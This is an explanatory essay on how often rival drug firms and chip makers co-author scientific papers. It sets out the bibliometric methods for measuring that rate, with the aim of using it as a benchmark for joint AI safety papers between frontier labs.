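# Joint papers between rival drug firms and chip makers as a yardstick for AI safety co-authorship

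## Why compare AI labs with drug firms and chip makers?

Companies that depend on research publish scientific papers, and competitors occasionally publish one together. A co-publication, or joint paper, is a paper whose authors list affiliations with two or more organisations. Companies usually co-publish with universities, hospitals or government laboratories. A rival-to-rival paper is a co-publication by two or more firms that sell competing products, whether or not other organisations are also listed. Scholars of innovation have counted joint papers in pharmaceuticals and semiconductors since at least the 1990s. Anyone can count them because every paper lists its authors' affiliations, whereas competitors keep most of their other dealings private.

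Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models, also compete for customers and staff, yet researchers from rival labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now sometimes write AI safety papers together. These are papers on preventing harm from AI systems. Whether ten such papers a year would be many or few depends on how often competitors in other industries write together. Drug firms and chip makers are useful comparisons because both industries depend on research, recruit from universities and have decades of papers on record.

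### Why a company publishes at all

At first sight, a profit-seeking firm should publish nothing. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 pointed out that research mainly produces knowledge, which other firms can use without paying whoever produced it. *Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, an MIT doctoral thesis (Lim, 2000), starts from this problem. Useful knowledge that reaches a firm that did not pay to produce it is called a knowledge spillover, and publishing a scientific paper is one of the easiest ways for a firm to create one.

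In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) traced patent citations to some 800,000 corporate papers from 1980 to 2015. They found that firms produced more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. In an earlier draft with the same title (2020), covering 3,807 listed American manufacturers, they also found that a firm's stock of papers was associated with a smaller gain in market value when rivals used the science. They did not present the draft's estimates as causal.

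Firms must therefore gain something from publishing. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and sorted the reasons it found into five groups. The most common reason, mentioned in 35 per cent of the studies, is access to outside knowledge. Academic scientists share data, laboratory details and unfinished results with people they expect to return the favour, and they may shut out people who never publish. The economist Nathan Rosenberg called a firm's basic research its admission ticket to these networks.

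A firm also has to understand what it hears once inside. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) coined that term for a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere. Their argument starts from the psychology of learning. People take in new material by linking it to what they already know, which is why students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, a firm that has done no work in a field will get little from the field's papers, however freely they circulate. A firm's own research therefore produces results and also helps it use other people's.

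Recruitment is a close second in the review, appearing in 34 per cent of the studies. Scientists want a reputation outside the company, and some will accept lower pay for the chance to build one. Rotolo and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of postdoctoral biologists looking for jobs, where more science-minded employers offered lower wages.

*Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character* (Hicks, 1995) makes the signalling argument, which bears most directly on joint papers. Much of what a research group knows is tacit skill that nobody has written down, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group is worth talking to. A paper reveals a little of this knowledge and signals that the group has more. It also builds the technical reputation a firm needs in order to trade know-how, because according to Hicks researchers barter such knowledge, and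 someone with nothing to offer gets nothing back. The firm still chooses what to hold back. By Lim's account, IBM published the general ideas behind copper wiring for chips but withheld the process recipes. If this is right, a paper by two rivals could be evidence that they have already traded know-how. It could equally be a first step towards a trade, or neither.

Publishing a result can also stop others from patenting it, because patent offices grant patents only for what is new. In 1994 the drug company Merck put data on human gene sequences into the public domain, which kept others from privatising genes that Merck might need for its heart and cholesterol drugs. About a fifth of the reviewed studies discuss this motive, but many of them are theoretical, and Rotolo and colleagues judge it the least tested of the five.

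The remaining groups of motives are reputation and sales. Drug firms publish trial results to persuade regulators and doctors. One study in the review found about 19 papers and 23 patents for each new drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2004. Investors read papers too. IESE Insight describes research on firms that suddenly lost stock-market analysts because brokerages had merged or closed. The firms responded by publishing more science, but their patent filings did not rise significantly. Because the firms had not chosen to lose their analysts, this is better evidence of a motive than most of the literature offers.

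The percentages in the review measure how often scholars discuss a motive, and are only weak evidence of how strongly it influences firms. More importantly, a firm can satisfy nearly all of these motives by publishing alone or with a university, so it needs a further reason to publish with a competitor.

### Writing with a competitor

One reason rival firms work together is cost. Some problems are too big for a single company, and *The Innovative Medicines Initiative* makes this case for partnerships between drug firms and public bodies. Another reason is that the firms may all face the same problem. *Trends in Personalized Therapies in Oncology* describes drug companies developing discovery tools through a consortium, an organisation in which several firms fund and share a programme of research. Every member may then use the tools as it likes.

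Such work is usually called precompetitive, meaning that competitors are willing to share the results because no product advantage depends on keeping them secret. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* repeats a software industry definition, "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all". Barrett (2020), in *Perspective on Data‐Sharing Requirements for the Necessary Evolution of Drug Development*, observes that most real sharing among drug companies happens either in precompetitive work or where there is little money to make, as in childhood cancers, rare diseases and global health. Shared research is therefore not always early. Work on a treatment for a rare disease may be very close to a product, but firms share it because they give up so little by doing so.

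How long a secret lasts also affects whether a firm will share it. Lim cites a 1985 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which found that rivals generally had the details of a new product within a year and of a new process within about 15 months, except for chemical processes. A firm that shares a result it expects to leak loses only the time it could have kept the secret, and gains a partner's contribution. Openness can also become a habit that competitors enforce on each other, since a firm that publishes can stop for a while if the others read its papers without publishing their own.

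The risk of losing a lead deters rival firms from writing papers together. A year's lead matters a lot in a market where products last two or three years, and a co-author from a competing firm learns more than a reader does, including what failed. Legal problems are another deterrent. Negotiations over ownership, intellectual property and development costs have often delayed early research between drug companies, according to *Trends in Personalized Therapies in Oncology*. Competition authorities also have reason to look closely at any agreement between competitors. Finally, someone has to choose the projects and share the results with everyone who paid for them.

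A joint paper binds a firm less than a formal alliance, so firms may accept one where they would refuse a contract. If these considerations matter, rivals should publish together mostly on shared tools, methods and standards, and less often as the work gets closer to something they can sell.

### Two industries that use science differently

Drug firms and chip makers are similar in the ways that matter for counting papers. In Lim's data for 1985 to 1997, 84 to 86 chip makers published 77,417 research articles in relevant journals, and 30 to 36 drug firms published 75,507. Earlier research had found large spillovers in both industries.

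Drug firms and chip makers have very different reputations for cooperation. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* credits chip makers with successful precompetitive work on standards and applied science, and repeats a 2010 judgement that drug companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share data. Chip makers had two American research consortia, Sematech and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, while Lim suggests that drug companies had fewer such collaborations. Drugs also stay on the market longer than chips and face stricter regulation. Comparing AI labs with only one of these industries would make the results depend on that industry's peculiarities.

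Drug firms and chip makers also rely on different kinds of research. *The relationship between research and innovation in the semiconductor and pharmaceutical industries* (Lim, 2004) found that from 1981 to 1997, drug innovation was closely tied to both basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding, and applied research, which seeks practical results. Chip innovation depended mainly on applied research, and many chip firms innovated often while doing little basic research of their own.

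The thesis, which covers a slightly shorter period, shows the source of the contrast. Lim classed each paper as basic or applied by its journal (cell biology and pure physics counted as basic, clinical medicine and electrical engineering as applied) and measured innovation by American patents. In any year, the top four chip firms accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of basic papers but only about 30 per cent of patents. The top four drug firms accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of basic papers and roughly the same share of patents.

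Large firms do more of everything, so Lim also calculated an index of how far basic research is concentrated beyond what the spread of patents would lead one to expect:

γ = Σ(sⱼ − xⱼ)² / (1 − Σxⱼ²)

Here sⱼ is firm j's share of all basic papers, xⱼ is its share of all patents, and the sums run over all firms. The index is zero when every firm's share of papers equals its share of patents. It was 0.13 for chips, close to what it would be if five or six firms did all the industry's basic research. For drugs it was 0.02, the same as if every firm did an equal amount. The chip figure mostly reflects IBM and AT&T, which published far more basic science than any other firm, while Motorola, Fujitsu and Texas Instruments patented heavily but published little basic science.

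According to Lim, those other chip makers absorbed outside science by hiring new PhDs, funding university research and writing papers with academics. A third of the chip articles and half of the drug articles had an academic co-author. Perhaps a firm needs only a certain amount of basic research, which Lim calls a "membership fee", and doing more adds little to what it can absorb. Drug firms may need more of it than chip makers. But they may also do basic research because it leads to drugs, and the evidence in the thesis isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

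The evidence for the contrast is weaker for drug firms than for chip makers. When Lim put both kinds of paper into one regression, an extra applied paper at a drug firm went with 0.18 more patents a year, and an extra basic paper went with no detectable change. At chip firms, an extra applied paper went with 0.37 more patents and an extra basic paper with 0.32 fewer. Data on individual scientists give better support. At Merck and DuPont, scientists who published a larger fraction of their papers in basic journals had more patents, mainly because of basic chemistry, while at IBM, AT&T and Intel they had fewer.

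Later work supports the drug finding but complicates the one for chips. Leten, Kelchtermans and Belderbos followed large drug firms from 1995 to 2015 and found that in-house basic research was associated with better innovation, more by helping firms absorb outside knowledge than by producing inventions directly. A Korean analysis of the chip industry from 1997 to 2017, *과학연구가 기술혁신에 미치는 영향 분석*, reports that high-performing chip makers also do basic research, to overcome technical problems. For the earlier period, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999), in *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery*, found that some drug firms were far more science-oriented than others in 1980, and that their lead took more than ten years to fade.

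### What a yardstick has to supply

The comparison first requires a frequency, the share of papers that rival firms write together. A footnote in Lim's thesis gives a rough figure. Of more than 75,000 articles in each industry, 1,032 chip articles and 1,618 drug articles had authors from more than one firm in the sample, which is between one and just over two per cent. Not all of these are papers between strict rivals, since the chip list includes Canon and the aircraft maker Grumman alongside Intel.

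How often rivals publish together means little unless we also know the stage of research. Two companies that jointly publish a way to measure defects in a crystal give up less than two that publish on a drug candidate, and an industry could have a high rate of joint papers even if its companies gave up little in any of them.

The last requirement is evidence that the firms behind a joint paper shared knowledge or worked differently afterwards. Such effects are easy to assume. Lim treats papers written with academics as a sign that firms were absorbing outside knowledge, reasoning plausibly that people who write together must learn from each other, but concedes that the firms' patents may have come from internal work unrelated to those papers.

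## How is the rate of joint papers between rivals calculated?

Another scholar could calculate a different rate from the articles behind Lim's figure of roughly one to two per cent, because a count of joint papers can reasonably be divided by several different totals. To see how much the rates can differ, suppose a field has produced 1,000 papers. Researchers at firm A wrote or co-wrote 100 of them, and researchers at its competitor, firm B, wrote or co-wrote 50. Both totals include two papers that the firms' researchers wrote together.

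The two joint papers make up 2 per cent of A's 100 papers and 4 per cent of B's 50. They also make up 1.4 per cent of the 148 papers from either firm (100 + 50 − 2, since the joint papers appear in both totals). All three percentages are correct, but the highest is nearly three times the lowest, so someone could choose between them to make the firms look close or distant.

Two of these percentages have names. If a and b are the firms' outputs and c is the number of joint papers, then:

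inclusion index = c / min(a, b) = 2 / 50 = 4 per cent

Jaccard index = c / (a + b − c) = 2 / 148 = 1.4 per cent

Van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?*, argue that neither index corrects for size. Their example uses words in documents, but the arithmetic is the same for firms on papers. In a set of 1,000 documents, two common words each appear in 300 and appear together in 90. Two rare words each appear in 20 and appear together in 6. The overlap is 30 per cent in both cases. But by chance alone, the common words would appear together in about 90 documents and the rare words in 0.4. The rare words therefore appear together 15 times as often as expected by chance, while the common words appear together about as often as expected.

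For the same reason, two large drug companies could share more papers than two small ones without being any more willing to work together.

### What chance alone would give

The remedy is to work out how many joint papers coincidence would produce. In the invented field, A's name is on a tenth of the papers and B's on a twentieth. If the names fell on papers independently of each other, one paper in 200 would carry both, which makes five papers in 1,000:

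expected joint papers = (papers of A × papers of B) / all papers = (100 × 50) / 1,000 = 5

The firms wrote two joint papers, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 2 / 5, or 0.4. A ratio of one means that two firms write together as often as expected by chance, and a higher ratio means that they do so more often.

Chance is an odd standard for companies because researchers mostly write with colleagues at their own firm. Almost any two firms are therefore likely to have a ratio below one, whether or not they compete, so a ratio of 0.4 is weak evidence that rivalry discourages A and B from writing papers together. It would be stronger evidence if pairs of similar firms that don't compete had a ratio of, say, 0.8.

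Small counts are a more serious difficulty. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a known average rate. With an average of five, the probability of two or fewer joint papers is:

e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2) ≈ 0.12

Two firms that paired up at random would write two or fewer joint papers about 12 per cent of the time. The usual 95 per cent interval around a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the underlying ratio could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4. If the firms had written one joint paper instead of two, the probability would drop to 4 per cent, below the 5 per cent threshold that many researchers use. A disagreement over whether a single paper counts could therefore change whether the result is treated as statistically significant.

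More papers solve this problem. If the field had 10,000 papers, with 1,000 from A, 500 from B and 20 from both, the ratio would still be 0.4, but 20 or fewer joint papers would occur by chance only about once in a million tries.

### Which papers are "all papers"?

The expected number also depends on the total in the denominator, which the person counting has to choose. The table uses the same two joint papers throughout and changes only the larger set of papers that includes them.

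| What counts as "all papers" | All papers | A's papers | B's papers | Expected joint papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.4 |
| A wider field where A and B publish nothing more | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Only papers with a company author | 250 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Only co-publications | 400 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 |

Widening the field makes the firms look ten times as close, because they work on the same narrow subject and most of the added papers are on subjects where they could not have written together. Restricting the total to company papers makes them look less close. The last row assumes that both firms write four-fifths of their papers alone. They seldom write together relative to everything they publish, but when they work with any outsider, they choose each other four times as often as chance would suggest. The first row is therefore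 suited to a study of whether competitors are open with each other, and the last to a study of whom firms prefer as partners.

Scholars who study cooperation between countries have argued about these choices for decades. *An empirical review of the different variants of the Probabilistic Affinity Index* (Chinchilla-Rodríguez, Bu and colleagues, 2020) applied seven versions of the observed-to-expected ratio, also called the Probabilistic Affinity Index, to 13.7 million papers from 2008 to 2015. The versions mostly ranked the partners of five countries in a similar order, but they agreed least for the United States, which published the most papers of the five. China and South Korea were preferred partners of the United States when the totals reflected links between countries, but not when they included every paper a country had published, many of them purely domestic. The versions are likely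 to disagree in the same way for an industry where a few firms publish very large numbers of papers.

The ratio is also erratic for small producers. A firm with five papers in the invented field has an expected count of 0.25 joint papers with B, so a single joint paper gives it a ratio of 4. For this reason, Chinchilla-Rodríguez and colleagues advise against ranking all partners by the ratio. They first pick the partners with a substantial share of the joint work and rank only those.

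### More competitors, more possible partners

Industries may also differ in how many rivals a firm can write papers with. Each firm has two possible partners in a group of three and 14 in a group of 15. A group of n firms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three firms make 3 pairs and 15 firms make 105.

Suppose every firm publishes 100 papers, including two with each rival. In an industry of three firms, 4 per cent of each firm's papers are written with a rival. In an industry of 15 firms, the figure is 28 per cent. Comparing the industries by this percentage would make the second look seven times as cooperative, even though each pair of firms writes the same number of papers together.

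Counting papers per pair avoids that mistake but can introduce another by ignoring how much each firm publishes. The 36 drug firms in Lim's largest yearly sample make 630 pairs, and the 86 chip makers make 3,655. On Lim's totals, that is about 2.6 joint papers per pair for drugs and 0.3 for chips. The gap is ninefold, although the industries' overall shares were 2.1 and 1.3 per cent. Much of it arises because the average drug firm published more than twice as many papers as the average chip maker. The expected number of joint papers depends on the product of two firms' outputs, so chance alone would give a pair of average drug firms over five times as many as a pair of average chip makers.

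The fairest measure for a whole industry is the total number of joint papers across all pairs of rivals divided by the total number expected, which adjusts for both the number of firms and their size. Few of the older studies published the pair-by-pair figures needed to calculate it.

### Papers with many authors

So far each joint paper has had two firms on it. A consortium may publish one with 12 firms, which links 66 pairs. If the analyst counts pairs, that paper counts as much as 66 two-firm papers.

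Under full counting, every organisation on a paper gets credit for a whole paper. Under fractional counting, the organisations share one credit, so three organisations get a third each. Suppose A and B wrote their two joint papers without anyone else, and A wrote its other 98 papers alone. Under full counting, joint papers make up 2 per cent of A's work. Under fractional counting, A gets half a credit for each joint paper, so they make up one of its 99 credits, or about 1 per cent.

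The same idea can be applied to the links in a network of firms. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) gives each link on a paper with n participants a weight of 1/(n − 1). A link between the only two firms on a paper counts as 1, and a link between two of the 12 consortium members counts as 1/11. The physicist Mark Newman had proposed the same weight for individual scientists in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, reasoning that someone with n − 1 co-authors divides their time equally among them and probably knows each of them less well.

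The choice between full and fractional counting can greatly change the results. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues mapped joint work among 750 universities, using 1.28 million papers from 2014. Universities grouped mostly by country under fractional counting, but national borders hardly showed under full counting. The difference came largely from 702 papers, 0.05 per cent of the total, that each had more than 20 universities. Removing them cut the number of links by 62 per cent. A single paper with 151 universities produced 151 × 150 / 2 = 11,325 links.

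Some researchers prefer fractional counting for many purposes because it gives each decision to write a paper the same weight. *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* (2016) replies that there are other schemes. Even with a weight of 1/11 each, the 66 links in the 12-firm consortium paper add up to 6, while a paper by two firms counts as 1. To count every paper equally, an analyst would have to divide by the number of pairs instead.

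The simplest way to measure how often rivals publish together is to count each paper once, however many firms signed it. Weighting papers is useful for measuring how close two particular firms are, since a paper with 100 authors is poor evidence that any two of them have met.

### Which papers count as rival papers

Before calculating the rate, someone has to decide which names on a paper belong to competing firms. Author addresses are inconsistent, and the rules for cleaning them can add joint papers between rivals to the count or remove them.

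Subsidiaries are the most common case. If a German drug company and its American branch appear in the data under different names, every paper they write together looks like the work of two firms. In *Research Networks of Pharmaceutical Firms*, Calero, van Leeuwen and Tijssen (2005) treated each company's operations in each country as a separate unit because they wanted to see how multinationals organise their research. Their links therefore include some within a single company, so counting them all as links between competitors would overestimate how often competitors cooperate.

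Mergers have the opposite effect when analysts classify old papers by current ownership. Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham were rivals until they merged in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline. A paper they wrote together in 1997 was a rival paper at the time, but it becomes an internal one if the analyst lists both firms under the later name, as Calero and colleagues did with companies that merged between 1996 and 2002. Using the owner on the date of publication would avoid this, but the analyst would have to trace the history of every firm.

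People who change jobs can produce a joint paper between rivals without any agreement between their employers. A chemist who moves from A to B may finish an old project at B and list both addresses. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (2019) names this as a limitation of its data, since two addresses may mean two current posts or an old employer and a new one. If one of the two joint papers in the invented case arose this way, excluding it would lower the ratio from 0.4 to 0.2.

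An analyst can look for authors with two addresses in recent papers, but this is much harder in older ones because bibliographic records used to list a paper's authors and addresses without connecting them. According to *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025), the database Web of Science has linked them only since 2008. With earlier records alone, an analyst cannot distinguish two researchers at two firms from one researcher with two addresses, and most of the classic studies of drug and chip companies cover years before 2008.

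One partial solution is to count only each author's main address. *Highly-cited papers in Library and Information Science (LIS)* (2015) ranks institutions in four ways from the same 305 papers, using either main addresses or all addresses, and either whole or fractional counts. Reporting results under more than one counting rule, as this study does, lets readers see whether a finding depends on the rule.

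Analysts also have to decide which firms are rivals. Many count every firm in an industry category, which includes suppliers and customers. Canon, which is on Lim's list of chip firms, sells the machines that print circuits onto silicon. A paper by Canon and a chip maker may be a supplier helping a customer, in which case neither gives up a lead over the other. Many large companies also compete in one market and trade with each other in another, so a strict analyst would have to judge each paper by its subject. Most studies don't do this, so their counts of joint papers between firms are best read as upper limits on the number of rival papers, except where mergers or missing subsidiaries have hidden some.

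*Research coauthorship 1900–2020* (Thelwall and Maflahi, 2022) reports that co-authorship grew continuously over that period. A longer author list is more likely to include a second firm, so a higher share of joint papers in 2025 than in 1995 could reflect a change in how all scientists work. Comparing each industry with other research from the same years would remove some of this effect.

### What a joint paper is evidence of

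Even when joint papers are counted carefully, Katz and Martin (1997) argue in *What is Research Collaboration?* that co-authorship is "no more than a partial indicator of collaboration". They distinguish collaboration between people from collaboration between institutions or countries, and show that institutions can collaborate without any of their researchers doing so. For example, a scientist who holds posts at two institutions can link them by listing both on a paper written alone.

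A count of joint papers can understate or overstate how much rivals cooperate. Much joint work never leads to a paper, either because it fails or because the partners want to keep the results private. Rivals have more reason than most to keep results private, so the count probably misses more of their cooperation than it does of cooperation between a firm and a university. The count may also include people who were named on a paper as a courtesy or for supplying samples, without any shared thinking.

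The case for counting papers is mainly practical. Calero and colleagues describe published articles as one of the few ways around the lack of comprehensive data on how firms cooperate, since most other evidence comes from case studies of a single company or industry. Papers are also public and dated, so anyone can check a count by looking up the addresses and repeating it. But Calero and colleagues, citing Katz and Martin, advise caution in treating such counts as conclusive.

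The defence supports modest claims. If two rivals published a joint paper, some people at both firms agreed to put their names to the same results, and neither firm stopped them. Comparing industries also requires assuming that each publishes about the same share of its joint work. If chip makers publish a smaller share than drug firms do, they could cooperate just as much and still have a lower rate of joint papers.

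## How often did rival drug firms publish together, and at which stages of research?

Large drug firms write most of their papers with outside partners, but scholars who count these papers seldom separate competitors from universities and hospitals. The rate for rivals therefore has to come from totals collected for other purposes. Evidence on the stage of research is also mostly indirect, because it usually covers joint papers with all kinds of partners.

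### Papers within and between companies

Calero and colleagues came closest to studying company-to-company papers directly. They started with a database of about 250,000 papers from 1996 to 2001 that had at least one author at a company in any industry. They then selected drug companies with at least five papers and kept only papers that listed two or more of these companies' national units, whether or not the units belonged to the same company.

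The papers involved 378 units. North America had 42 per cent of them, the 15 countries then in the European Union had 37 per cent, and Pacific Asia, mainly Japan and Taiwan, had 18 per cent. The strongest links were between North America and the European Union, though some of these were within a single company.

Thirty-five multinationals, which owned 149 of the 378 units, had laboratories in different countries that published together. In 19 of these companies, headquarters and the foreign laboratories wrote papers with each other and with other companies. At Bayer, for example, all the foreign laboratories published with the German headquarters and with Bayer's American laboratories, and its Japanese laboratory also published with other companies in its region.

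In another 13 multinationals, the foreign laboratories had weak links with headquarters and found their own partners. GlaxoSmithKline's laboratories in France and Spain tended to work with companies in their own region, while its Swiss laboratory had partners in several regions. In the remaining three companies, the foreign laboratories published only with headquarters, which handled all contact with outside firms. One of these was Baxter, an American healthcare company with laboratories in Germany and Belgium.

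At a company like GlaxoSmithKline, then, two laboratories whose scientists know each other may arrange a paper with a competitor themselves, without any agreement between the companies' managers.

The patterns do not show how many of the papers were between competitors, and listing merged firms under their later name makes this harder to work out. Some of the especially strong link between GlaxoSmithKline's British and American operations may come from papers that Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham wrote together as competitors. The same rule hides any papers that Astra and Zeneca wrote together before they merged in 1999.

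This is a serious flaw in a count of rival papers. If firms that already work together are more likely to merge, the rule removes the rivals that cooperated most.

### Fewer papers, more partners

Rafols, Hopkins and colleagues (2012), in *Big Pharma, little science?*, followed a smaller group of firms for longer. They collected 160,841 papers that the 15 largest European and American drug firms published from 1995 to 2009. These firms account for more than half of the drugs that have reached the market since 1950. Pfizer published the most papers, with 23,290, and Boehringer Ingelheim the fewest, with 3,036.

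The firms' combined output fell by about 9 per cent over the period, while the number of papers in the journals they used most grew by 16 per cent. Rafols and colleagues link the fall to outsourcing and to laboratory closures after takeovers. Sanofi-Aventis, for instance, went from about 1,200 papers a year to about 400, and 64 per cent of its development projects came from outside research by 2011. An earlier study, *Is the commercialisation of scientific research affecting the production of public knowledge?* (Tijssen, 2004), found signs of a decline in company papers between 1996 and 2001. According to Rafols and colleagues, Robert Tijssen also cautioned that firms might be doing as much research as before but publishing less of it, perhaps because they feared leaks before they could patent.

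Meanwhile, the share of the firms' papers with outside partners rose from 62 per cent in 1998 to 72 per cent in 2009. Most of this rise probably reflects the general growth of teamwork in biomedical science rather than a move towards openness by drug firms. In a sample of papers from the journals where drug firms published most, the share with more than one organisation rose slightly more, from 55 to 66 per cent.

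Drug firms also led a smaller share of their joint work over time. A drug firm's employee was the first author, usually the person who did most of the work, on 43 per cent of papers with outside partners in 1998 and 35 per cent in 2009.

Few of the partners seem to have been companies. About 40 per cent of the firms' papers had an outside partner from across the Atlantic, and Rafols and colleagues describe the vast majority of these partners as public research organisations. *The landscape of scientific publication activity by Big Pharma*, from the Leiden research centre CWTS, covers 23 firms from 1995 to 2016 and describes their collaborators as mainly universities. Academic co-authors are also common in other industries. Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano (2018) looked at firms across many industries and found that 58 per cent of their papers from 2011 to 2015 had an academic co-author.

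More recent counts cover more firms but have the same limitations. *Production and uptake of Open Access publications involving the private sector* (Yegros-Yegros and van Leeuwen, 2018) covers more than 91,000 papers that 23 large drug firms published from 2009 to 2016. It does not separate the firms' partners by type, and it too assigns a firm's old papers to its current owner.

### Mostly clinical work, at least with universities and hospitals

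Work on a new drug begins with discovery. Biologists look for a disease mechanism that a drug might affect, and chemists make molecules that might affect it. Molecules that do well in tests on cells and animals go on to clinical trials in people. The first trials usually test safety in healthy volunteers, the next test for an effect in a small group of patients, and the last involve much larger and more varied groups.

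Drug firms' joint papers are mostly about clinical research, judging by *The importance of geographical distance to different types of R&D collaboration*. It covers papers that Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Takeda wrote with outside partners from 2000 to 2012. It includes only four disease areas for each firm, two where the firm was strong and two it was only starting to explore. Of the 24,561 papers, 19,854 (81 per cent) were clinical and 4,707 were basic.

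Any paper with a subject heading for humans counted as "clinical", so the 81 per cent probably includes laboratory work on human tissue as well as trials. The figure also covers all outside partners, including hospitals. Because trials take place in hospitals, these partners would raise the clinical share even if drug firms published only basic research with each other.

The drug firms' output as a whole moved in the same direction. Rafols and colleagues found that biology and chemistry were still the largest subjects but shrinking, while cancer medicine, rheumatology, health services research and computational biology grew. In brain research, the firms moved from neuroscience towards psychiatry and clinical neurology. In CWTS data, the number of papers on clinical trials doubled between 1995 and 2015, although total output fell slightly.

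A comparison of solo and joint papers gives weaker support. *Open innovation*, a master's thesis by Fonke (2021), examined 59,023 papers by 62 drug firms from 1994 to 2002. Papers that a firm wrote alone appeared in slightly more basic journals than papers with outside partners. But at least 80 per cent of the solo papers date from the first four years, so the comparison may partly be between earlier and later research. The thesis also classes only 13 per cent of papers as solo work, whereas Rafols and colleagues found no outside partner on 38 per cent of papers in 1998. The two samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that one of the studies misclassified some papers.

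The only direct evidence about rivals comes from maps of three companies' partners. *Asymmetric Power of the Core* (Rikap, 2019) traces which organisations wrote papers with Roche, Novartis and Pfizer and which ones shared their patents. It concludes that large drug firms jointly produce "mainly generic knowledge modules" (roughly, pieces of knowledge not tied to one product). The firms relied on universities and other less powerful partners for work closer to a product, and these partners usually got no share of the patents. Rikap's later chapter, *Technological cooperation and competition among big pharmaceuticals*, reports that each company's map for 2008 to 2017 contained a cluster of large drug firms.

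This fits the expectation that rivals share work that gives neither a product advantage. However, a cluster on a map only means that the firms' names tended to appear on the same papers. It doesn't show how many papers they shared, and one large project with many companies could produce a cluster by itself.

There are also reasons to expect some late-stage papers between rivals. Rafols and colleagues point out that a firm has normally patented its molecule before trials begin, so publishing the results gives away little that a competitor could copy. Regulators and doctors want the results anyway. In this respect, a clinical trial may be safer to share than early chemistry, even though the drug is much closer to being sold. But firms also use trial papers to show that their drug is better than a competitor's, which the competitor has no reason to co-author.

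Firms seem to be more careful in the diseases that bring in most of their money. In the six-firm study, distance reduced the number of joint papers more in a firm's strongest disease areas than in the ones it was exploring. The study attributes this partly to firms' need to prevent leaks, which may be easier with a partner nearby. An equally possible explanation is that scientists in established areas have built up local contacts over many years.

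### Did rivals meet directly or through a hospital?

Two drug firms can appear on the same paper without having worked closely together. For example, a university hospital may have run a trial that used a drug from each firm and listed an employee of each among dozens of authors. The firms could then have dealt almost entirely with the hospital. In other cases, the firms may have planned the project together, as they do in some consortia, including those on drug safety.

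The published counts do not distinguish between these routes, but several findings suggest that the indirect one was common. Rafols and colleagues mapped the 15 firms and the 50 organisations with which each had published most. The lists could have contained 750 different organisations, but the map had only 286, so the average partner was on more than two firms' lists. Many rivals therefore worked with the same universities and hospitals, though not necessarily on the same papers.

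The number of drug-firm papers with more than 20 organisations also at least doubled between 1995 and 2009, and two organisations appearing together on a paper that large is weak evidence of a working relationship. By the end of the period, about two-thirds of joint papers had a first author from outside the drug firms, so someone other than a drug firm was often in charge.

Much of the published research on individual drugs happens outside companies. In *Importance of scientific collaboration in contemporary drug discovery and development*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2020) examined papers on several drugs, including two competing injections that lower cholesterol. Companies took part in 43 per cent of the 403 papers on alirocumab and 51 per cent of the 400 papers on evolocumab. They took part in 13 per cent of the 8,018 papers on sildenafil, the much older drug sold as Viagra.

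Alirocumab also shows why two drug firms that publish together may not be rivals in any useful sense. Sanofi and Regeneron compete elsewhere, but they developed alirocumab together, so a joint paper on a trial of it covers a product in which both had a stake. A simple count would treat that paper the same as one by Sanofi and Amgen, which sells the competing drug evolocumab.

Other contact between rivals does not appear in author lists. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* separates papers that drug firms' employees helped write from papers that only acknowledge the firms' funding. Two competitors that paid for the same hospital study would be in the second group, so a count of author affiliations would miss them. Rafols and colleagues add that company scientists have sometimes written papers that appeared under academics' names.

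### Between 1 and 3 per cent of papers

Rafols and colleagues did not report how many papers the 15 firms wrote with each other, but their totals limit the number to a narrow range. A paper by Merck and Pfizer counts toward both firms' totals but appears only once in the database. The surplus in the table below is the sum of the firms' totals minus the number of distinct papers.

| Firms | Sum of the firms' totals | Papers, each counted once | Surplus |
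|---|---|---|---|
| 8 European | 86,287 | 84,863 | 1,424 |
| 7 American | 79,669 | 78,194 | 1,475 |
| All 15 | 165,956 | 160,841 | 5,115 |

At most 5,115 papers, or 3.2 per cent of the total, were shared. That figure assumes every shared paper had exactly two of the firms on it. A paper by three firms adds two to the surplus and a paper by four adds three, so if some papers had more than two firms, fewer shared papers would account for the same surplus.

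The European and American groups' paper counts add up to 163,057, which is 2,216 more than the number of papers in the database. At least 2,216 papers, or about 1.4 per cent of the total, must therefore belong to both groups, meaning that each had at least one European and one American firm.

Rafols and colleagues separately estimate that papers between European firms inflate the European sum by 2.5 per cent, but the table implies 1.7 per cent. If the higher estimate is correct, the European firms published about 700 fewer different papers than the table shows. That would lower the floor, which is the number of papers with firms from both continents, to about 1,500, or 0.9 per cent. The ceiling would stay the same because it does not depend on the regional figures.

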